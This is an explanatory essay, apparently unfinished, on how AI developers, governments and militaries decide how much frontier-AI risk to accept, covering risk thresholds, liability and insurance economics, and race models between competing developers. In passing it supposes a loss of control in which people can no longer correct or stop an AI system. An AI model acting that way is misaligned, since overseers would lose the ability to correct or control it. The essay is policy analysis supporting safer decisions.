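# How companies, governments and armed forces decide how much risk to accept in developing advanced AI

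## What it means for an organisation to accept a risk

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies build these models, civilian governments regulate and buy them, and armed forces want them for tasks ranging from office work to planning campaigns. These organisations all have to decide how much danger to accept in return for what the models can do, and they do so in very different ways.

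In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the US defence secretary told his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend, so he was in effect telling them to accept systems that sometimes do something else. Companies that sell AI systems make a different sort of public statement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company will not release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

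Neither position is fixed. In June 2026 the US administration issued two directives on AI, which Klare (2026) interprets as a turn towards caution in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The two positions still differ, but describing what the Pentagon has accepted and what the companies have refused requires some definitions.

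### The vocabulary of risk

The standard terms come from ISO 31000, the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A companion ISO document, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Guide 51, ISO's guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk more narrowly as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the narrower definition for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect people, and most writers on AI safety also use the word this way.

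On the broad definition, a risk is anything that might keep an organisation from meeting its objective. A general whose objective is to stay ahead of an adversary therefore runs a risk by waiting, and the January memorandum weighs that risk against the risk of misbehaving software. On the narrow definition, delay counts as a risk only if somebody comes to harm because of it. Some disagreements about whether an army is "taking risks" with AI are about which definition applies.

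Risk appetite is the broad amount and kind of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. A company may have a large appetite for commercial risk and almost none for legal risk. Risk tolerance is narrower. ISO describes it as readiness to bear residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In practice, it is a specific level of a given risk that the organisation says it will not exceed. A model that can help people write malicious software poses less risk once its developer has added filters and account checks, and this lower level is the one to compare with the tolerance. AI companies seldom state a tolerance precisely enough for anyone else to make that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer less than 25% for defining tolerances that outsiders could verify.

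Under ISO's definition, an organisation accepts a risk when it makes an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and keeps monitoring it afterwards. An organisation that goes ahead without assessing the risk has therefore taken it without accepting it. ISO also notes that residual risk can contain risks nobody has identified, so no acceptance is ever fully informed. This matters little for an aircraft part with decades of failure records, but it matters more for AI because developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have trained it. By this standard, the January sentence is closer to a declaration of risk appetite than to an acceptance, because it ranks two kinds of risk without giving a level for either and does not concern any particular system.

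Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to existing risk. Criminals broke into computer networks long before AI could help them, so it makes little sense to attribute all cybercrime to a new model. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that limits for such dangers should usually refer to the increase AI causes, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. This approach works less well where AI would create the danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that there is no earlier rate to subtract for a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

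A marginal risk figure also depends on its baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in use, including human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose that ten models are released in turn, and each adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster to the chance that existed before it. Each model's marginal risk is only 1 in 10,000 when measured against its predecessor, but the tenth model's is about 1 in 1,000 when measured against the world before the first. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found developers inconsistent about which of these comparisons they were making. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing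 models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as probability and severity of harm. Regulators of older technologies have used such limits for decades, and Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

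AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which set limits in terms of what a model can do and use that as a proxy for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum also describes compute thresholds, which are based on how much computing power was used in training. These are easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum treats them as a first filter at best.

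Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but that capability thresholds are easier to test. Risk thresholds are more principled because people care about harm, and a model's abilities matter only through the harm they lead to. Whoever sets a risk threshold has to say how much harm is too much, and others can then compare the answer with what society tolerates from reactors or aircraft. A capability threshold depends on the same judgement but leaves it implicit. However, nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, because catastrophes are rare, there is little past data, and attackers adapt. A developer can at least test in a laboratory, before release, whether its model helps a novice through a difficult procedure.

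They advise a company to decide first how much risk is too much, then use that figure to help identify which capabilities would create that much risk, and then rely mainly on limits on those capabilities when it makes decisions. Risk estimates should count for more if they improve.

Companies that skip the first step may misjudge how much harm an ability could do. The same ability may be nearly harmless where attackers are few and defences are good, and intolerable elsewhere, and testing the model alone does not show which situation applies. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate without a link to a concrete scenario of harm. One objection to estimating risk is false precision, since a shaky probability can make a decision that managers have already made look respectable. *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), proposes using coarser bands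 of expected harm, with the response to each band fixed in advance. An assessor then only needs to find the right band, which is easier than finding the right number.

### From a limit on deaths to a test

Suppose a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the deaths gives an expected 0.1 deaths a year, or one a decade. That is an average over many years with no attack and a rare year with 1,000 deaths. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 100,000 deaths has the same average, and so does the certain loss of one person every ten years. Few people would regard the three as equally bad, which is a good reason to write down probability and severity separately and not just their product.

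No experiment on a model will return the answer "1 in 10,000". To get from the limit to something testable, an assessor needs an estimate for each link in a chain:

- how many people seriously attempt such an attack in a year;
- what share of them could master the technical work without the model, and what share with it;
- how likely it is that nobody stops them;
- how likely it is that an attack which goes ahead kills 1,000 people.

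For small probabilities, and if the model changes only the technical success rate, the added yearly risk is roughly

attempts × (share able with the model − share able without it) × chance of not being stopped × chance of 1,000 deaths.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one attempt a year, one attacker in ten escapes detection, and one attack in a hundred kills 1,000 people. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 1,000, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 permits a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who can do the technical work. The developer can test for this by recruiting volunteers with a suitable background, giving half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and setting everyone a harmless task of similar difficulty. If the success rate with the model is more than ten points higher, the model fails.

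The pass mark depends on the figures used to set it. If there are ten attempts a year instead of one, the permitted rise falls to one percentage point, which is much harder to detect. If 5% of volunteers succeed unaided, an experiment needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise by the usual statistical standard, but about 8,000 for a one-point rise. A guess about the number of terrorists in the world therefore determines both how strict the test is and whether anyone can afford to run it. A workable limit also has to include a rule for what to do when results are inconclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached the company's highest level of concern.

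A developer may still be able to release a model that fails the test. If the model raises the success rate by thirty percentage points with its safeguards off, the developer could meet the limit with safeguards that block two-thirds of that help. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards work rather than on what the model can do without them, which makes it a question about residual risk.

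Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a calculation of this kind with real evidence, for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. He estimated his model's six parameters from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. His capability threshold has two parts: AI enables a further 10% of science graduates in a controlled trial to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If an AI model crossed this threshold and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their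 median estimates were a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths.

An estimate with a range that wide can still show whether a risk is within a limit, but only if the risk is far from that limit. Every epidemic in Righetti's central range kills far more than 1,000 people, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies. His figure for the world without AI assistance is already 15 in 10,000, so a limit on the total would have been exceeded before any model existed. AI assistance adds 85 in 10,000. Even if he has overstated that increase tenfold, it is more than eight times what the limit allows. The ten-point pass mark that seemed reasonable under the invented figures is much too lax under his.

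### Whose risk, and whose decision

A number such as 1 in 10,000 does not show who chose it or for whom. To compare organisations, it helps to ask who gains if a project goes ahead, who bears the harm if it goes wrong, who sets the limit, and who may waive it.

A patient who chooses a dangerous operation stands to gain from it and would also bear any harm, which makes the choice easy to respect. An AI company collects the revenue from a new model, but strangers would suffer most of the damage from an attack that the model made possible. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-makers an externality. It gives the company a reason to accept more risk than the public would, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

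Public regulators set the risk limits for aircraft and reactors. Frontier AI developers have largely set their own, although Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. The power to waive a limit can matter as much as the limit itself. The risk acceptance authority is whoever may approve going ahead with a known residual risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Department of War created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute. In both cases, the organisation that wants to proceed also decides whether to make an exception.

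Companies, civilian governments and armed forces answer the four questions differently, but their decisions overlap. The January memorandum commits the department to fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that permit "any lawful use". The department's risk appetite and the companies' limits therefore apply to the same product. Because armed forces belong to states, a government can also restrict a model through a civilian department while its military presses for that model without the developer's restrictions.

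## Why a company, a state and an army weigh the same danger differently

A company, a government and an army could agree exactly on how likely a new AI system is to cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to build it, because each counts different gains and losses. The disagreement is easiest to measure for an organisation that goes by expected value, which means weighting each gain or loss by its probability. Such an organisation should go ahead as long as its gain is larger than the probability of catastrophe multiplied by what the catastrophe would cost it. The highest probability at which going ahead still pays is therefore

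break-even probability = gain from going ahead ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion. If the company goes ahead with the project, it gains $50 billion and society gains $200 billion, including the company's share. The company can lose at most $100 billion, its entire value. It therefore breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 50% (50 ÷ 100), while society breaks even at 2% (200 ÷ 10,000). Between those probabilities, the project makes money for the company on average but leaves society worse off.

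This calculation counts the gains whether or not the catastrophe happens. If they arrived only when nothing went wrong, the company would break even at a 33% chance of catastrophe and society at just under 2%. Neither version predicts what directors would do, and few would knowingly take a one-in-three chance of destroying their company. The figures show that the company's finances alone give it little reason for restraint.

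### What a company stands to lose

Most of the harm in this example is an externality. Courts can correct for that by making the company pay, but they cannot collect more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how people and firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

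Limited assets also affect how much care a company takes once it has decided to go ahead. Suppose the catastrophe has a 2% probability and extra testing would halve that probability. The testing is worth $100 billion to society (1% of $10 trillion) but only $1 billion to the company (1% of $100 billion). A measure that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion but left the probability unchanged would be worth nothing to the company, because either loss would bankrupt it.

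Firms in this position can take too much precaution, because if they go bankrupt, they would have lost the money they spent on safety anyway. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this never happens when precaution reduces only the size of the harm. It could happen when precaution makes an accident less likely, but the effect is slight here, because a 2% chance of bankruptcy in effect makes safety spending 2% cheaper, while the company ignores 99% of the benefit.

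The legal standard also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell finds gives it a stronger incentive to be careful. If due care meant halving the 2% risk, the company would spend up to $2 billion to meet that standard and escape liability, twice as much as it would spend under strict liability. But it would then pay nothing for any harm from the remaining 1% risk, so it would have no financial reason to abandon the project.

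The prospect of a government rescue weakens the incentive further. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this "charity hazard" among the things that can make firms careless. If the company expected the government to cover half of its losses, it could lose only $50 billion, the same amount it stands to gain, so it would break even at a 100% probability of loss.

### When a government can ignore risk

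At a 2% probability, the expected loss to society is $200 billion, which the calculation treats as no worse than losing $200 billion for certain. Most people are more cautious with their own money, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than they can expect to get back. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments need not be this cautious. When the public bears the risks of a public investment, they wrote, "the total cost of risk bearing is insignificant" (quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

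Their reason is that taxpayers share the risk. If a dam could gain or lose $1 billion, each of 100 million taxpayers would have $10 at stake and would hardly notice the outcome. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the effect through variance, a measure of how widely results are spread. Halving a stake quarters its variance, and the cost of bearing a small risk is roughly proportional to variance. Two people who split a risk therefore bear half the original cost between them, and 100 million people together bear about a hundred-millionth of it. The government can then judge the dam by its expected return alone.

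Spreading risk across a population works only if each person's share becomes negligible as the population grows, and if the project's results are independent of people's other income. Foldes and Rees (1977) point out in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that public goods fail the first condition, because everyone receives the benefit however large the population is. Similarly, when a catastrophe strikes everyone, a larger population means more victims without reducing the harm to each. Even a $10 trillion loss that can be divided among 100 million households comes to $100,000 each.

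The assumption that losses are independent of national income also fails, since people would suffer the loss just as their jobs and savings disappeared. According to the OECD, British Treasury guidance ignores the link between a project's results and national income on the grounds that many projects are small compared with the economy. That reasoning does not extend to a disaster large enough to cause a depression. Even for ordinary projects, *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Baumstark and Gollier, 2014) attributes the theorem's wide influence to a misreading.

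Accounting for risk aversion makes a large difference. In an OECD example, people who normally consume 100 face a 20% chance of a flood that would cost them 90. Their expected damage is 18, but with fairly modest risk aversion they would pay 42.5 to eliminate the risk. If society valued avoiding an AI catastrophe at the same multiple of its expected cost, its break-even would fall from 2% to below 0.9%.

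That is what a government acting purely for its citizens might accept. Ministers and officials also have their own incentives, some of which make them more cautious and others less. Voters notice a disaster more readily than a benefit they never received. A minister who expected blame for the whole catastrophe but credit for only a tenth of the gains would break even at 0.2%. A minister who expected half of the danger to come after leaving office, and ignored that half, would break even at 4%. A government that counted only harm to its own citizens would also break even at 4% if half of the damage fell abroad.

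Secrecy usually favours taking the risk, because voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about and outside experts cannot point out mistakes in it. Legal immunity has the same effect. People can sue the US federal government only where it has consented, and its main consent to negligence claims, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, excludes many policy judgements and wartime combat activities. A government could pay far more in damages than any company, but courts often cannot order it to, and when they can, the money comes from taxpayers rather than the officials who made the decision.

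### The cost of coming second

An army has to consider what happens if an adversary gets the technology first. Suppose abstaining would bring a 50% chance of a $500 billion strategic loss, such as defeat in a regional war, and going ahead would remove that chance. Avoiding this expected loss of $250 billion adds to the gain from going ahead, so the state's break-even rises from 2% to (200 + 250) ÷ 10,000, or 4.5%.

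The result depends heavily on how bad defeat would be. The break-even would be 12% if the strategic loss were $2 trillion, but 52%, slightly above the company's, if the loss were $10 trillion. A state that regards defeat as no better than the catastrophe can therefore accept as much risk as a company that escapes 99% of the damage. Nobody can measure the cost of a war that has not happened, and the people who estimate it often work in the armed forces or intelligence services and rely on secret evidence.

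The break-even risk also depends on which harms the decision-maker is responsible for. A general who ignored the civilian gains but counted the whole catastrophe would break even at a 2.5% risk. If he counted only $1 trillion of military damage, he would break even at 25%. All of these figures treat the adversary's behaviour as fixed, whereas in models with several competitors each side can react to the others.

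Armies also have a strong reason for caution, because their own soldiers are among the first to suffer when a weapon malfunctions. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. An AI system that fails in battle also does nothing to prevent defeat. If the system in the example had a 40% chance of failing when the army needed it, going ahead would avert only $150 billion of expected strategic loss, and the break-even would fall to 3.5%.

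*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that governments will be even more cautious customers than businesses, and that military and national security users will have "zero tolerance" for AI systems that behave unpredictably. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum, which put speed ahead of perfect alignment.

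Reliability also removes only part of the danger. A targeting system that always hits what a commander has chosen can still do great harm if he chooses badly. CNAS itself warns that governments may press developers to relax safeguards against misuse. An army can therefore insist on reliable weapons and still object to limits on how it uses them.

### Customers, reputation and staff

Customers can also push companies towards caution. CNAS drew on published research and dozens of interviews to compare how strongly four markets would demand safety. Businesses tend to be careful buyers because a faulty AI system could expose them to lawsuits or disrupt essential services. Developers may therefore compete to show that their models are reliable. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40% of its revenue by 2030.

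Consumers exert less pressure. They may worry about their own data, but they have little reason to consider harm to other people and usually cannot tell how safe a product is. Government buyers are the most likely to consider catastrophic harm, since governments would have to deal with the consequences. When a developer uses a model only internally, no customer can demand that it be safe. CNAS notes that fewer people can misuse such a model, but that its developer may see less need for safeguards and faces less outside scrutiny. This applies to some of the most advanced systems, because leading developers use their own models to build the next ones.

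Even cautious businesses may struggle to buy a safer product. Developers publish documents describing their models' tests and limitations, but CNAS finds that the documents follow no common standard and are hard for buyers to apply to their own situations. As a result, some businesses may buy riskier systems than they intended, and others may buy nothing.

More fundamentally, customers pay mainly for their own protection. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its records, but little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. CNAS considers it plausible that some of the benefit spills over to everyone else, but has not measured this. Trout similarly concludes that markets do more to prevent accidents that hurt a firm's customers than those that hurt outsiders.

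A company's reputation gives it a strong reason to prevent moderate accidents. If an incident caused $1 billion of harm but reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the company would have more reason to prevent it than society would. This incentive fails for the largest disasters, because the company's reputation is part of the $100 billion it is worth and would be lost along with the company. Trout adds that an accident at one developer could damage the whole industry, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did for American nuclear power. The developer responsible would bear only part of that cost, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident.

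Employees have some influence because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. But employees often own shares and so benefit from their company's growth, and they do not always side with the people overseeing it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

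### Insurance and liability for very large harms

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careless developers more, inspect their procedures or refuse to cover them. But companies that could not pay for a catastrophe have little reason to buy insurance against it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have borne. For the AI company, that share would be 99%.

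Insurers are also wary. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August 2026 that they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. According to CNAS, some had already added exclusions to general liability policies because they struggled to identify and quantify the risks. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover, as *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported. Its insurance had not fully covered a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

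Governments could make insurance compulsory. If the company in the example had to insure the full $10 trillion at a fair price, its premium would equal the probability of catastrophe times $10 trillion, and its break-even would fall from 50% to 0.5%. This is stricter than society's 2%, because the company would pay for all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefits. Its break-even would match society's if it had to insure only $2.5 trillion. Full liability could therefore stop worthwhile projects, if the benefits to everyone else are as large as the example assumes.

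Compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. A fully insured company loses nothing in an accident, so it has a reason to take care only if the insurer can see how careful it is and adjust the premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that insurance requirements tend to reduce risk when insurers can observe care and to weaken the incentive to take care when they cannot. For frontier AI, the effect would depend on whether insurers can judge a developer's testing and security better than anyone has so far.

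Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a specialist could. He proposes compulsory cover limited to catastrophic risks, ideally from a single insurer that the major developers would own jointly. Because the developers would share the cost of one another's disasters, each would have a reason to want the others inspected. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants governments to help build an AI insurance market, but to speed up adoption. That aim can conflict with inspection, since the cheapest cover may come from insurers that inspect the least.

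The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises his proposal, which combines strict liability with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. He also wants courts to impose punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one.

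Suppose 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe. Punitive damages of $10 billion for each near miss would make companies pay for the expected $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages would have to be $1 trillion each, which no company in this position could pay. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses first. He also accepts that courts could not reasonably hold a developer responsible for the harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to hurry.

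Shavell considers several other remedies, including extending liability to a company's owners, punishing individuals under criminal law and regulating safety directly. Large technology companies hold stakes in some leading AI developers, so making owners liable would put more money at risk. Regulation does not depend on how much anyone can pay, but the regulator has to know which precautions to demand. A company that follows the rules also does not pay for the harm it could still cause, so it may take on too many dangerous projects.

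### Where the calculation breaks down

The example assumes everyone agrees on the probability of catastrophe. In practice, estimates differ widely, and Trout argues that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many start-ups. Suppose the true probability is 5% but the company's managers believe it is 0.5%. If they would accept any risk up to 50%, the mistake doesn't change their decision, but if they sincerely apply society's limit of 2%, it leads them to go ahead with a project they would otherwise have rejected.

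Companies are also not run purely for profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits them to aims beyond returns to shareholders. Their executives may also care about the welfare of strangers, or about how they will be remembered.

The calculation is least useful when the catastrophe would kill the people making the decision. Limited liability protects an executive's house and savings, but not her life. If she would accept at most a 1% chance of dying for what success would bring her, her personal break-even is 1%, however much her company could afford to lose. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility by signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

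But fear of death does not remove the externality. The executive is weighing her own life, while billions of people who have no say in the decision would die with her. She may also accept a 10% chance of dying if she expects enough from success, perhaps a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill her. And if she believes a rival will soon build an equally dangerous system, she won't expect abstaining to make her much safer.

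## How competition raises the risk each developer will take

When several organisations develop AI at once, the danger depends on how much risk each of them takes, and each responds to what it expects the others to do. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant could do better by changing only their own choice.

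*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much of the later work on AI races builds on.

### A race between two teams

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

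Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much of a capability gap a team can close by dropping precautions. If µ is 1, the least capable team can draw level with the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own. If µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap.

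Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth s × (1 − e) on average, with its own, worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it 0.01 × ½. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

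s × e = ½, so s = 1 ÷ (2e).

At full enmity, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If both teams chose complete safety, each would have the same chance of winning and twice the expected payoff. But each team then has a reason to cut its safety. Going from 1 to 0.99 while the other team stays at 1 adds 0.01 to its expected payoff through a better chance of winning, and the added risk of disaster takes away only 0.005.

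With n teams, the formula becomes s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
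| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the teams know. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. For example, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (µ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

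The race is at least as safe when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength as when they have information. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, as does a strong team that learns a rival is close. Whether the race is more dangerous when teams also know their rivals' strength, rather than only their own, depends on enmity (e) and µ. At full enmity, knowing about rivals is at least as dangerous. At e = 0.5, it is safer than knowing only their own strength when µ is 1, but more dangerous when µ is 2 (a 23% risk against 19%).

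In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. They also find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### When a lead makes a competitor more careful

When both teams know each other's capability, how careful the leader can be depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level at least 0.2 lower, so its AI would work with probability s − 0.2 at best. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking worthwhile is its lead divided by e. At full enmity, a lead of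 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.8 reduces that risk to 20%. Halving enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety level as doubling its lead.

This assumes that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead let chance affect who wins. A number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage counts. If two evenly matched states are equally safe and one lowers its safety by a tenth of the maximum, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, and to 88% when m is 20. The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness, because states have little reason to cut corners on safety when doing so barely improves their chances.

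Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. When m is 6, a state level with its rival can raise its chance of winning to about 65% by giving up a tenth of complete safety. Ignorance of one's own capability remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but few governments could arrange it.

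Four historical cases illustrate how beliefs about a rival's progress can affect a race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Proof of Soviet weakness might have prevented that race. The Sputnik launch, by contrast, showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and they sped up their own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals to do the same. Most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have stayed out of that race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

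Each case fits one combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, but four hand-picked cases cannot test the theory. The missile race was also partly a competition to build more of an existing weapon, which the model does not cover. Fear of a German bomb helped push the Manhattan Project forward despite Edward Teller's worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so competition with Germany cannot explain all of the project's risk-taking.

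A lead can also make a race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. If it waits long enough, it masters the technology and can use it without risk. Suppose two states are level and both intend to wait. Each has an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average, where a disaster costs 1. Deploying early then pays if

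enmity × chance that the attempt ends the race > 2 × chance of disaster.

A state with enmity of 0.5 would accept up to a 10% chance of disaster in a single attempt if that attempt had a 40% chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster.

A state that is behind in the race gambles on technology it barely understands if it minds losing a lot and its cruder technology works well. In one illustration, such a gamble has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, whereas a state that has caught up can get the same performance with a 1% chance. In this case, narrowing the gap makes the race safer. If the state doesn't much mind losing, or its cruder technology works poorly, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. A state so far behind that even a gamble would probably fail has no reason to try.

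The model sometimes has several equilibria, and these results concern the least dangerous one. They differ from Armstrong's because in his model the leader can always hold off the laggard by being reckless enough. Stafford and colleagues let the laggard deploy its own technology, so its desperation directly creates danger.

Safety research can also backfire in their model. With enmity of 0.3, reducing the chance of disaster in a full-strength attempt from 21% to 16% makes the race more dangerous overall, because at 21% there is an equilibrium in which neither state makes such an attempt, while at 16% both always do. Further reductions make the race safer, because both states are already making full-strength attempts.

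### Firms, states and the possibility of a truce

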